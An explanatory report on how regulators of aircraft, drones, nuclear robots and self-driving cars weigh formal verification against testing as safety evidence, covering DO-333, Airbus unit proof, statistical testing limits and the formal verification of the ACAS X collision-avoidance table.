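# Formal Proof and Testing as Safety Evidence: How Regulators of Drones, Nuclear Robots and Self-Driving Cars Weighed Them

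## What proof and testing can each show a regulator

Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive computer search to show that a program, or a model of it, satisfies a written property. Testing means running the program or the whole machine and observing what happens. Developers of drones, nuclear robots and self-driving cars use both to support the claim that a machine is safe, and aviation, nuclear and road vehicle regulators have to decide how much weight to give each. A proof covers every case, but only within a mathematical description of the machine, whereas a test can involve the real machine but covers only the cases that somebody tried.

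### A robot arm and a door

Suppose a robot arm works inside a fenced cell with one door. Its controller has three modes: idle, ready (it has checked that the door is shut and is about to start the motor) and moving. The door is either open or closed, so the system has six states, each a combination of mode and door position. The specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, is that the arm never moves while the door is open. In the first design, the controller goes from idle to ready only if the door is closed, then starts the motor, and a lock holds the door shut while the arm moves.

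Model checking is an automatic search through every state that the model can reach. The tool begins at the initial state, idle with the door closed, and lists every state that can follow in one step, then every state that can follow those. It stops when it finds no new states or finds one that breaks the property. Here it finds a violation after three steps: the controller checks the door and goes to ready, somebody opens the door before the lock engages, and the motor starts. The tool prints this sequence, known as a counterexample, and the engineer can see from it that the repair is to engage the lock in the same step as the check. On the repaired model, the search reaches four of the six states, and none of them breaks the property. Because the search has covered every reachable state, the property holds for every run of the model, however long.

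A tester could easily have missed the fault, because it appears only if the door opens in the instant between the door check and the motor starting. Pressing the start button ten thousand times with the door shut would produce ten thousand correct starts. *Formal Methods and the Certification of Critical Systems* (Rushby, 1993), a report sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA, explains that software's behaviour changes in discrete jumps, so good behaviour in one case gives little reason to expect it in a neighbouring case that nobody tried.

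In theorem proving, a person builds a proof with a program, called a proof assistant, that checks every step. The natural method for the arm is induction, which means showing that the property holds at the start and that no step can break it. Induction on the property itself fails even for the repaired design, because the state "ready with the door open" satisfies the property, since the arm is not moving, but the next step would violate it. The person therefore has to prove a stronger property, that the door is closed whenever the arm is ready or moving. This is true at the start because the arm is idle. No step can break it, because the controller enters ready only with the door closed, starting the motor does not affect the door, and the door can open only while the arm is idle. The original property follows from the stronger one.

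Finding that stronger statement took some insight, and the proof assistant does not produce a counterexample when an attempt fails. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) accordingly ranks theorem proving as the method that demands the most experience. Model checking needs little guidance, but models easily grow too large to search. If the cell had fifty doors, a plain search would face more than a quadrillion combinations of open and closed, while the inductive proof would work almost unchanged for any number of doors.

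Computer checking also catches mistakes that human reviewers miss. Rushby and Friedrich von Henke used a proof checker to examine a frequently cited journal proof that an algorithm keeps the clocks of a fault-tolerant computer synchronized. They found that the main theorem and four of its five supporting lemmas were false as stated.

### Three gaps between a proof and a safe machine

Rushby advised readers to mentally replace "proof" with "logical calculation". Like an engineer's numerical calculation, a proof can fail because the requirement was mistaken, the model does not match the world, or the calculation contains an error. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) ask developers who rely on formal verification to argue that they have avoided essentially the same three problems, with separate evidence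 for each.

A controller can meet its specification and still be unsafe or useless if the specification is incomplete. The door property does not protect a technician who is already inside the cell when the door closes, and a controller that never starts the arm satisfies it. With one door, a careful person can find such omissions in an afternoon. Traffic is harder because safe driving must first be defined mathematically, as the company Mobileye tried to do with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, its rules for safe distance and response.

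A proof about a model applies to the real machine only as far as the model matches the machine and its surroundings. In the model, the door is closed when a variable has the value "closed", but in the real cell a sensor supplies that value, and the sensor can stick. The model also lets the arm stop instantly, which no heavy arm does. Hawkins and colleagues consider such simplifications hard to justify for complicated machines in complex places, and they advise developers to use formal methods there with caution and in combination with testing. Luckcuck and Farrell, two researchers in formal methods, also point out that decisions made by explicit symbolic rules are often easier to verify than those made by neural networks.

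In an April 2026 experiment, automated testing of a program with a sound proof found two bugs, both outside what the proof covered. Ten AI agents had written a file-compression program and proved, in the proof assistant Lean, that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published on kirancodes.me, describes how a programmer had another AI agent test the code with about 105 million automated runs. The agent found no memory faults in the proved code, but it found one bug in an unproved part of the program and another in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that the proofs assume works correctly. This was one program tested over one weekend, so it is limited evidence of where faults remain in proved software, and the clean result for the proved code is itself only test evidence.

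A proof tool is sound if it never accepts a false theorem. Rushby did not think unsound tools were much of a threat. Most of a theorem prover's complexity lies in the search for a proof, where a bug only stops the user from finding one, while a small and heavily used core applies the rules of logic. An interim British defence standard of the time required developers to repeat machine-checked proofs on a second, different tool. Rushby thought the money would be better spent on examining the assumptions.

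Recent events complicate that view a little. In July 2026 the team behind Lean (2026) fixed a fault in its core that would have let a malicious program obtain a "proof" of any statement. Patrick Hulin had found it with help from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later Lean released a fix for a second fault. An independent checker did not share this one, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered it, showed that a forger could fool both Lean and the checker by combining it with an unrelated bug in the checker. According to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, that bug was in the implementation, not the underlying logic, and nobody could trigger it through Lean's ordinary interface. Both faults posed little risk to honest users. But Rushby's reassurance rested partly on a user and a tool checking each other's work, and a regulator who receives a finished proof cannot assume that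 whoever produced it was trying to find mistakes.

People can also disagree about how much of a system a proof covers. In the 1980s an agency of the British Ministry of Defence designed a microprocessor called Viper for safety-critical uses, and a company that licensed it advertised a proof that the chip conformed to its specification. A review commissioned by NASA concluded that the designers had simulated and informally checked the chip extensively but had not formally verified it. The company sued in the High Court, alleging that the claim of proof was negligent misrepresentation, but dropped the case when it went into liquidation. According to Rushby, the scientific papers on Viper were scrupulously clear about what the proofs left out. He regretted that the dispute was about the meaning of "proof" instead of whether the chip was fit for its purpose.

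### How much testing is enough

Statistical testing means running many trials drawn from expected use and counting the failures. It needs no model of the machine's internal workings, but it takes a lot of testing to support even a modest claim. If a machine fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). After n failure-free hours, a tester who wants 95% confidence can rule out every rate that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand failure-free hours therefore support a claim of no more than one failure in about 330 hours.

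Aviation's target is far stricter. FAA guidance from 1988 used a figure of about one in a billion flight hours for any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. Rushby repeats a derivation that starts with a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failures apiece, and none of the hundred is to happen in the life of the fleet, each can occur at most about once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need three billion failure-free hours to support that figure, or some 342,000 years on a single machine.

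Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in 1993, with slightly different numbers, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They assumed a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. At that rate, a tester should expect to need ten billion hours of testing to see one failure. That would take 1.14 million years with one unit on test, or 114 years with ten thousand.

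They also examined two shortcuts. The first is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 after six bugs were removed. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 removals, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The second is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Showing by testing that joint failures are rare enough would take the original number of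 hours.

Systems that act rarely need less testing time. By Butler and Finelli's formula, a program that receives one input a day, and that testers can run in a tenth of a second, would need about 1.3 years of testing, compared with a million years for a flight controller. They doubted that many real-time systems fit this description. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified.

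For cars, test evidence is measured in miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, started from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. RAND later gave a rate of 1.12 for 2015, which lowers the distance only to about 267 million miles. If the cars do kill people at about the human rate, they would have to drive much further, 8.8 billion miles, to measure that rate to within 20%.

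Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that self-driving cars were safe before they went on sale. That conclusion holds for deaths and for fleets the size of those in 2016. Reported injuries are about seventy times more common than deaths, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show statistically that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers. In under seven weeks, ten thousand cars could drive the 275 million miles needed to show the same for deaths, but a regulator who had to approve the cars before so many were on public roads would already have decided.

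All these figures assume that the software stays fixed and that the testing represents real use. An update produces a different program, so strictly speaking the count restarts, unless the developer can show that the change doesn't affect safety. A hundred million miles on dry motorways can bound the death rate only for dry motorways. Simulation lets a tester run far more cases, including ones too rare or dangerous to stage, but a simulator is a model of the world, and the developer has to defend its accuracy just as someone offering a proof has to defend the model behind it.

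### The safety case

Neither kind of evidence is enough alone for most machines, so developers usually combine them in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For the robot arm, the top claim might be that the arm cannot strike anyone who enters the cell. That claim would rest on a proof that the controller never starts the motor with the door open, test records for the door sensor and the lock, a measurement of how long the arm takes to stop, and a procedure for making sure the cell is empty. In the argument, the developer explains why these together support the claim.

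The format is useful because it turns the gaps into claims that the developer has to defend. In the argument patterns of Hawkins and colleagues, a successful proof supports only the claim that the property holds in the model. The developer must argue separately that the property captures the intent of the safety requirement, that the model represents the machine in its surroundings, and that the analysis is trustworthy. For testing, the developer must likewise justify the coverage of the tests and show that the test platform resembles the real one, as well as pass the tests.

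### Three legal settings

In aviation, the authority approves a design before it enters service. An airliner needs a type certificate from the FAA in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in Europe. To earn it, the applicant shows that the design complies with each applicable rule, using a method the authority accepts, known as a means of compliance. The one-in-a-billion figure applies to aircraft systems, not to the software inside them. Software does not wear out, its faults are present from the start, and the required rates are too small to measure, so the guidelines that Rushby described assigned software no reliability number and had certifiers look at how carefully the developer built it. A proof is useful here if the authority grants it certification credit, which means the authority agrees that the proof satisfies a required objective without other evidence.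 The industry supplement DO-333 covers how formal methods can be used to earn that credit.

British nuclear regulation sets goals and leaves the method to the operator. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses each site, and its *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)* states that most licence conditions leave the specifics to the "dutyholder", the organisation responsible for safety. Condition 23 requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and condition 14 requires proper arrangements for producing such cases. Under *Safety cases*, ONR's current guide for inspectors, the operator owns the case and must use it to show, among other things, that it has reduced risks as low as reasonably practicable. An operator may therefore offer proofs, tests or both, and an inspector judges whether the whole argument is adequate. Academics and the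 regulator have written a white paper on what this approach could mean for autonomous robots. *Safety cases* dates from June 2026, when ONR replaced two older guides after a government-commissioned taskforce had called for a reset. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) explains that the regulator wants safety cases to be practical documents again, rather than paperwork produced mainly to satisfy the regulatory process.

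No federal agency in the United States approves a new car model before it goes on sale. Under a 1966 law, manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Congress required these standards to be objective, and they typically set out a test for a particular piece of equipment, such as brakes, lamps or seat belts. After cars go on sale, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys and tests some of them, investigates suspected defects and can order a recall. Where no standard covers a function, the manufacturer has nothing to certify and no obvious way to submit a proof or the results of a hundred million test miles. States can require their own permits, as California does for self-driving cars. At the federal level, proofs and test results are most likely to matter after something has gone wrong, when the agency has to decide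 whether a vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety.

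## When aviation authorities let proof replace tests

When Rushby wrote his report for the FAA in 1993, an aircraft manufacturer could submit a proof alongside its tests but was unlikely to be allowed to skip a test because of it. From 2002, Airbus used proofs in place of some tests, under terms it agreed with the certification authorities. In 2011, a supplement to the industry's software standard let any manufacturer seek approval to do the same. These rules also apply to larger drones that go through ordinary certification, but the FAA has approved some small ones based on flight hours instead.

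### Rushby's advice to the FAA

Rushby's report, *Formal Methods and their Role in the Certification of Critical Systems* (1995), was advice and did not bind the FAA. It is a version of a chapter he prepared for an FAA handbook that guides the agency's specialists on new technology. He wrote the report mainly for FAA certifiers who had no experience of formal methods.

Certifiers at the time worked from DO-178B, software guidelines that two industry bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, had published in 1992. DO-178B sorts software into five levels by the harm a failure could do, and at level A a failure could prevent safe flight and landing. It sets objectives for each stage of development and leaves the process to the developer. Engineers write high-level requirements, break them down into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, write the source code, and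 compile it into the executable code that runs on the aircraft's computer. They must check each product against the one before. They can check the requirements and source code by reviews and analyses, but for the executable code DO-178B provides only for testing. Much of this is unit testing, in which engineers run each small piece of the program separately to see whether it meets its low-level requirements.

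DO-178B also allowed a developer to propose an alternative method, with a rationale showing that the system would still meet its safety objectives. Rushby thought the authorities were unlikely to relax unit testing without considerable evidence. He had heard estimates that unit testing took up to 30% of development costs, so developers had a strong motive to ask. But unit tests run the compiled program, so they can catch errors that the compiler introduces, which a proof about source code does not cover.

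He also thought there were better uses for proof. Robyn Lutz had studied 387 software faults that testers found in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Of the 197 with potentially serious effects, only three were programming mistakes. About half of the rest came from flawed requirements, and about a quarter from mismatches between components. In aircraft, the worst documented faults were in the software that coordinates redundant computers. On the 44th test flight of an experimental F-16, each of the three flight-control channels marked the others as failed, although no hardware had failed. The pilot flew home on a single channel.

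Rushby therefore recommended that a few highly skilled people apply proof to these coordination algorithms early in the design, in addition to the existing tests. He also advised that developers write out the argument in readable form, and that certifiers weigh it together with human review and other evidence such as tests, rather than accept a proof tool's result by itself.

### From special permission to a standard route

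A joint committee of RTCA and EUROCAE began revising DO-178B in March 2005. Its terms of reference called for as few changes as possible to the core document, so the committee put new techniques into separate supplements, as Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012) describes. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) lists members of the formal methods subgroup from the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), as well as from NASA, Airbus, Dassault Aviation and Rockwell Collins. The committee had hoped to finish in 2008 but published DO-178C, with the formal methods supplement DO-333, in late 2011.

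RTCA and EUROCAE are not regulators, so publication alone did not oblige any authority to accept a proof. The authorities accepted proof as evidence through their own guidance. The FAA's Advisory Circular 20-115D and EASA's AMC 20-115D, both from 2017, name DO-178C and its supplements as an acceptable means of compliance for airborne software, but not the only one. A manufacturer that follows DO-333 no longer has to argue that proof is admissible evidence, though it still has to persuade the authority that its particular proofs are adequate. Wiels's *Formal Methods in Aerospace* describes certification as a negotiation that runs throughout each aircraft's development, with agreed departures from the standards recorded in a Certification Review Item.

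### The conditions for credit

In 2010, a year before the final text, four members of the drafting subgroup described the planned conditions in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues). An invented example shows what each condition involves. Suppose a function limits a rudder command to 25 degrees either way. Its low-level requirement is to pass on any command between −25 and 25 unchanged, output 25 for anything higher, and output −25 for anything lower.

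The engineer has to state this requirement in a notation whose grammar and meaning are defined mathematically. A common form is a contract, which lists what the function may assume about its inputs and what must then be true of its outputs. Somebody must also check the contract against the original sentence, to confirm that code proven to meet the contract would do at least what the sentence requires. If the engineer types 52 instead of 25, and the programmer codes from the contract, the proof will succeed even though the limit is wrong.

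The analysis method has to be sound, so a tool that finds many bugs but misses some does not qualify. False alarms are allowed because they waste time without hiding a fault.

The developer must then list and justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can send. The rudder proof might assume that the command is always an ordinary number. But computer arithmetic also has a special value for meaningless results such as zero divided by zero, and that value is not above 25, below −25 or in between. The developer has to show that this value can never reach the function, or add a case for it.

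A tool can implement a sound method incorrectly, so the developer must qualify the tool. DO-178B distinguished tools that can insert an error into the aircraft's software, such as code generators, from verification tools, which can only fail to find one. A proof tool is a verification tool. In practice, according to *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, the developer runs such a tool on representative cases and checks that it gives the expected results. This scrutiny is fairly light, and it would probably have missed the faults found in Lean's core in July 2026, since ordinary use did not trigger them. DO-178C added a stricter category for verification tools whose results a developer uses to justify skipping other work. Between 2014 and 2016, NASA had Rockwell Collins put the model checker Kind 2 through a simulated qualification and published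 the results to help applicants and authorities.

#### Replacing structural coverage

Developers who use unit tests must also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. At level A, they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if the brakes work only when the left and right wheels are both on the ground, three tests are enough: both down, only the left down, and only the right down. Code that no test exercises points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that isn't needed to meet any requirement.

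A proof doesn't run the program, so there is no coverage to measure. DO-333 provides four other checks with the same purpose, which Moy and Ledinot (2013) explain in *Testing or Formal Verification*:

- The developer shows that a proof exists for each requirement and verifies the assumptions behind it.
- The developer shows that the requirements are complete, in the sense that they specify an output for every possible input and the conditions for every output. If the rudder contract had one case for commands above 25 and another for commands below 25, it would leave out exactly 25, and a tool could find that gap.
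- The developer shows that data flows only where the design intends. If the rudder function also read the cabin temperature, this check would expose it.
- People look for code that corresponds to no requirement. DO-333 rules out formal analysis for this search, because no practical tool can find every instance.

The completeness check cannot guarantee that the requirements are complete, because no tool can detect a requirement nobody thought of, such as reducing the rudder limit at high speed. Under the draft that Brown and colleagues described, a developer who could not demonstrate completeness had to return to structural coverage analysis, which relies on tests.

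#### From source code to running code

Most proofs are about source code, but the aircraft runs the compiler's output. The developer therefore has to show that what was proved about the source also holds for the executable code, which answers the objection Rushby had raised. Moy and Ledinot mention three aids: banning language features that make the translation hard to follow, choosing compiler settings that preserve the program's structure, and tracing the executable code back to the source. A more ambitious option is to use a compiler that has been proved correct, or a separate program that checks each translation. For SPARK, a programming language designed for proof, an article in Military Embedded Systems suggests compiling the contracts into the program as checks that run during integration tests. The developer then repeats the tests without the contracts and confirms that the outputs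 are identical.

#### The tests that remain

Proof cannot replace testing entirely. Brown and colleagues expected testing to remain mandatory and the primary means of verifying executable code. The developer still has to run the software on the real computer to show that the two work together. Souyris and colleagues add that Airbus usually develops the flight-control hardware almost from scratch along with the software, so the large software test campaigns also catch hardware faults. Replacing tests with proofs leaves fewer chances to find those faults.

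### Unit proof at Airbus

Airbus began replacing some tests with proof before the standard covered the practice. It started moving formal verification tools from research into its software teams in 2001, and from 2002 it used a technique it called unit proof in place of unit testing. According to Moy and Ledinot, unit proof replaced some testing of parts of the critical software on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport.

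During detailed design, an engineer writes the low-level requirements of each function as a contract and states which data the function may use. A programmer writes the function in C. The proof tool Caveat, which Airbus had qualified as a verification tool, extracts the actual flow of data from the code, and the engineer compares this flow with the design. Caveat then tries to prove that the code fulfils the contract for every permitted input. If the proof fails, the engineer works through it interactively to find out whether the code is wrong or the tool could not complete the proof unaided. Airbus built these steps into its ordinary development system so engineers can repeat the proofs automatically when they change the code.

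DO-178B was still in force, so Airbus had to present unit proof as an alternative method of compliance and get the certification authorities to agree to it. Caveat could show that a property held in all cases, but the hard part was coverage, which meant showing that the properties together described everything the code did. Airbus demonstrated this to the authorities with a combination of formal proof and human review, and analysed the compiler's output separately. The authorities accepted the package. The published accounts, written by engineers who developed the method or worked with it, give Airbus's argument but not the authorities' reasons for agreeing.

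Airbus found that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, even with the extra analysis of compiled code, mainly because it made maintenance easier. Moy and Ledinot give no figure for that saving, but they do give one for Dassault Aviation, which experimented with proof on the flight-control software of its Falcon business jets, in units averaging about 50,000 lines. There were a few hundred properties to prove, most of them simple limits on the value of a variable. Abstract interpretation, a technique that calculates a range certain to contain every value a variable can take, proved about 85% of them, and engineers proved the rest from contracts. Setting up the analysis took an expert about a month. The manual analysis it replaced also took about a month, but engineers had to repeat it for every release, so Dassault saved nothing on the first release and roughly a month on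 each later one. This is evidence about effort more than about replacing tests, because Dassault had never used tests for this job.

Unit proof can also miss mismatches between functions. When one function calls another, Caveat uses a stand-in for the second function instead of examining it. If the rudder function returns degrees and its caller expects radians, both can satisfy their own contracts while the rudder moves to the wrong angle. Airbus relied on integration tests to catch such mistakes and to check timing and the high-level requirements, which its engineers wrote in ordinary language. In 2009 it was working on proofs of groups of functions, but it had not yet settled how to argue their coverage to the authorities. Souyris and colleagues knew of no cost-effective way to prove that a whole avionics program met its requirements.

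### NASA's worked examples

After DO-333 came out, other companies had rules but few examples to follow. In 2012 NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to produce some. The resulting *DO-333 Case Studies*, by Cofer and Miller, applies theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to the same two-channel flight guidance system. For each technique, it shows what evidence a developer could produce and which DO-178C verification objectives that evidence could satisfy.

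The report shows that DO-333's paperwork can be completed for a realistic system using quite different methods. Cofer and Miller do not present the work as a complete certification effort, and no authority had to approve an aircraft based on it. The Airbus case is stronger evidence of what regulators will accept, because the decision there applied to real aircraft.

### Why the authorities could agree

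An obvious explanation is that the software was small, predictable and thoroughly specified. The evidence supports this, except that only the code Airbus proved against requirements specific to that code had to be small. Airbus's programs as a whole were not small. Astrée, an abstract interpretation tool, can analyse control programs of 500,000 lines and prove that they contain no errors such as division by zero. Nobody has to write a requirement for that kind of property, because it is the same for every program. For proofs against specific requirements, Airbus kept to single functions, and in its later research to modest groups of them, because it wanted the proof tool to complete most proofs without help.

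The written requirements probably mattered more. Airbus already specified each function separately, because the standard required low-level requirements and engineers needed them for unit tests. Unit proof checked the same functions against the same requirements, but for all inputs instead of a sample. An authority could therefore judge whether a proof could replace a test it already understood. It can't make that comparison for a neural network, because nobody writes a requirement for each of the numbers that training produces.

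The predictability of Airbus's most critical programs also helped. Engineers fix the order of tasks at design time, and a single processor follows that order. The experimental F-16's computers, however, ran independently, so the timing between them varied at random. The engineer in charge of the flight tests concluded that this had made the system impossible to test fully. A proof about one function would not have helped with faults that arose between computers.

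The authorities were also taking a fairly small risk. Developers still ran integration tests as well as proofs, and coding errors were already rare by the time an aircraft entered service. According to Moy and Ledinot, from the time DO-178B appeared until 2013, nobody had attributed a death to software that failed to implement its requirements. Airbus had won credit for using proof on routine code, where Rushby thought existing methods already worked well, rather than on the coordination problems where he thought proof was most needed. The main gain was lower cost, since developers could spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development.

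This kind of credit does not cover whether the requirement itself is right, as a fatal accident in Warsaw in September 1993 illustrates. According to press reports that Rushby collected, a Lufthansa A320 landed fast with one wing high. Its software prevented braking until both main landing gears were on the ground, which took nine seconds. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. Lufthansa concluded that the landing system was one of the causes. Unit tests could have fully exercised the braking condition, and a proof could have confirmed that the code implemented it for every input, but both would have checked the code against a rule that was wrong for that landing.

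### How widely manufacturers use it

Certification files are mostly confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many approvals in 2025 and 2026 rest on DO-333. Software that Airbus verified partly by proof is in daily airline service on the A380 and on the A350, which is still in production. Beyond Airbus, few companies have said publicly that they dropped tests because of a proof.

Darren Cofer, by then at Collins Aerospace, the large supplier that succeeded Rockwell Collins, addressed the question in *FM@Collins* (2019). His answer to whether formal methods could satisfy certification objectives was "maybe", with a pointer to DO-333. He said they could eliminate some testing but not all of it, and he thought the real reason to use them was to reduce costs. Collins had first used one of its automated tools for certification in September 2018, on software that alerts the crew to problems,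 and it estimated the saving at $1.5 million on one programme. The tool uses formal methods to review designs and to generate tests that engineers had previously written by hand, so it made testing cheaper but did not replace the tests with proofs.

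## Collision avoidance for drones: proved algorithms, approval by simulation

Airbus used proof to check code against requirements that its engineers had already settled. For a system that keeps a drone away from other aircraft, the hard part is deciding the requirements, including which way the drone should go, how early, and how close is too close. Researchers at NASA, and others paid by the FAA, applied proof to those decisions. They found faults in one system and helped a panel choose the definition of a safe distance for another. But applicants submit test results, not proofs, to meet the standards for this equipment.

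### Advice from a table

The FAA began developing the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) in the 1970s, after a series of mid-air collisions. TCAS tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, and all large passenger aircraft must now carry it. Engineers designed its logic around the geometry of flight paths. For its successor, ACAS X, the FAA's developers instead had a computer work out the best advice for billions of situations in advance and store the results in a table. Both systems are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

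To build the table, the designers use a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each aircraft climbing, descending or turning from one moment to the next. They set a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for each advisory, since needless alerts distract pilots. A computer calculates the average penalty to expect over the rest of the encounter for every situation and possible advisory. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a near collision and 5 for an advisory (both figures are invented). If the chance of a near collision is 1 in 1,000 with no advisory and 1 in 10,000 with an instruction to climb, the average penalty is 10 points without the instruction and 6 with it, so the system tells the pilot to climb. If the chance with no advisory is only 1 in 2,000, the average penalty without the instruction falls to 5 points, and the system waits. The table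 therefore allows slightly more risk in order to reduce the number of alerts.

In flight, ACAS X estimates where both aircraft are, interpolates between the nearest table entries and picks the advice with the best score. It sometimes adjusts the scores, for instance near the ground. The version for crewed aircraft gives only vertical advice, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more".

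ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can also advise horizontal manoeuvres because drones are smaller and slower, according to sUAS News' *The New ACAS Xu MOPS DO-386* (2021). RTCA (2020) published the ACAS Xu standard, DO-386, in December 2020, with a second volume describing the algorithms.

### Where the advice is provably safe

The FAA's TCAS office funded researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory to examine ACAS X while it was still in development. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) covers the version for crewed aircraft. The researchers could not prove that ACAS X prevents every near collision, because two aircraft may already be too close for any manoeuvre to help. Instead, they worked out a safe region for each advisory, the set of positions and speeds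 from which a pilot who follows the advice cannot have a near collision.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level and head-on at the same height, closing at 800 feet per second, and ACAS X tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. In the model, the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more. At that minimum, the aircraft reaches the advised rate after about 3 seconds and is 100 feet higher after about 5.6. The two aircraft close by some 4,400 feet in that time and must still be at least 500 feet apart, so the advice is safe only if they start more than about 4,900 feet apart. If the pilot takes five seconds to react and flies level meanwhile, the required distance grows by 4,000 feet. The full model is stricter still, because it allows the pilot to drift the wrong way during the delay.

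Researchers call this a hybrid model because it combines continuous motion, described by differential equations, with separate decisions by ACAS X and the pilot. The team used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that if an encounter starts in a safe region, and every new advisory is safe when ACAS X issues it, the aircraft never have a near collision. This holds however often the advice changes, and for every flight path that obeys it. The proof is an induction, like the one for the robot arm, and shows that the aircraft stay inside the safe region of the current advisory at each step. Assuming only that no near collision has happened so far would not be enough to prove the next step, because two aircraft can be far apart and already unable to avoid one.

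The team wrote each region as two formulas and proved them equivalent. The first refers to every future moment of the encounter, which suits the safety proof. The second uses only the current positions and speeds, so a computer can check it with simple arithmetic. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) puts the human effort behind the ACAS X proof at hundreds of hours and offers a way to derive the second kind of formula automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows that the proof can be reused, carrying the safety theorem over from one formula to the other with little extra work.

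The theorem assumes that ACAS X knows every position and speed exactly. It also assumes a single intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed and has no collision avoidance system of its own. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) dropped the straight-line assumption and treated the encounter as a game between two pilots. They proved that, under stated conditions, the first pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents a near collision, however the other responds. They still had to limit how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre, since nobody can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft.

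### Checking the real table

The designers of ACAS X had not used the safe regions to compute its table, so the proof about those regions did not yet apply to the system. The team therefore used a program to check the table's advice against the formula for each of the 648,591,384,375 combinations of position, speed and previous advice. An entry counted as a counterexample if its advice was outside the safe region and some other advice would have been inside.

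With a three-second reaction time, about 15 billion entries, or 2.3%, were counterexamples. The other 97.7% cannot all be counted as safe, because they include entries for which no advice was provably safe. A follow-up paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), found a similar number of counterexamples among only the roughly 196 billion entries where no advisory was already in force, a share closer to 8%. Neither percentage is the chance of getting bad advice in flight, because the designers spaced the entries more closely where danger is greater and the comparison gave unusual encounters the same weight as common ones.

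In one counterexample, an aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while another, 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet above, was descending at the same rate. Without any advice, they would have crossed heights before they met and passed about 1,000 feet apart. The table's advice was "do not climb". A pilot who obeyed would have levelled off into the other aircraft's path, and some 20 seconds later the two would have been 67 feet apart in height. Jeannin and colleagues traced the fault mainly to poor estimates of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving that part of the system.

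Many counterexamples were less serious, because ACAS X often gives mild advice first and strengthens it later. In stress tests of the full system on a selection of these encounters, later advisories resolved many of them. The team then proved a second set of regions that allow for one correction. Under 16 assumptions about the pilot's delay and acceleration, between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained, at most 0.14% of the table.

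In one of these, an aircraft was descending at 2,000 feet per minute. Another was 300 feet above it and 1,500 feet away, descending faster and closing slowly. The table's advice was to maintain the descent. Even the strongest descent that ACAS X can request, 2,500 feet per minute, would not have kept the aircraft clear, but an instruction to climb would have.

The developers tested the system with their own method, encounter simulation. A program generates encounters from a statistical model of how aircraft fly, or takes them from recorded flights, and runs the system on each one in realistic detail. According to the 2016 paper, these simulations independently revealed a fault very like the "do not climb" case. Simulation also shows how often problems are likely to occur, which a count of table entries cannot. An earlier round of testing for this family of systems used 1.5 million simulated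 encounters. If that many representative encounters all ended safely, the 3/n rule would put the risk below about two near collisions per million encounters. Faults that appear only in rarer situations could still go unnoticed.

The safe regions rested on proof, but Jeannin and colleagues called the table comparison a thorough test, "not a verification". They had checked only the table's entries, whereas ACAS X usually interpolates between entries in flight. Interpolation can select advice that is not the best choice at any of the entries it draws on. The comparison also left out the adjustments that ACAS X makes to the scores in flight.

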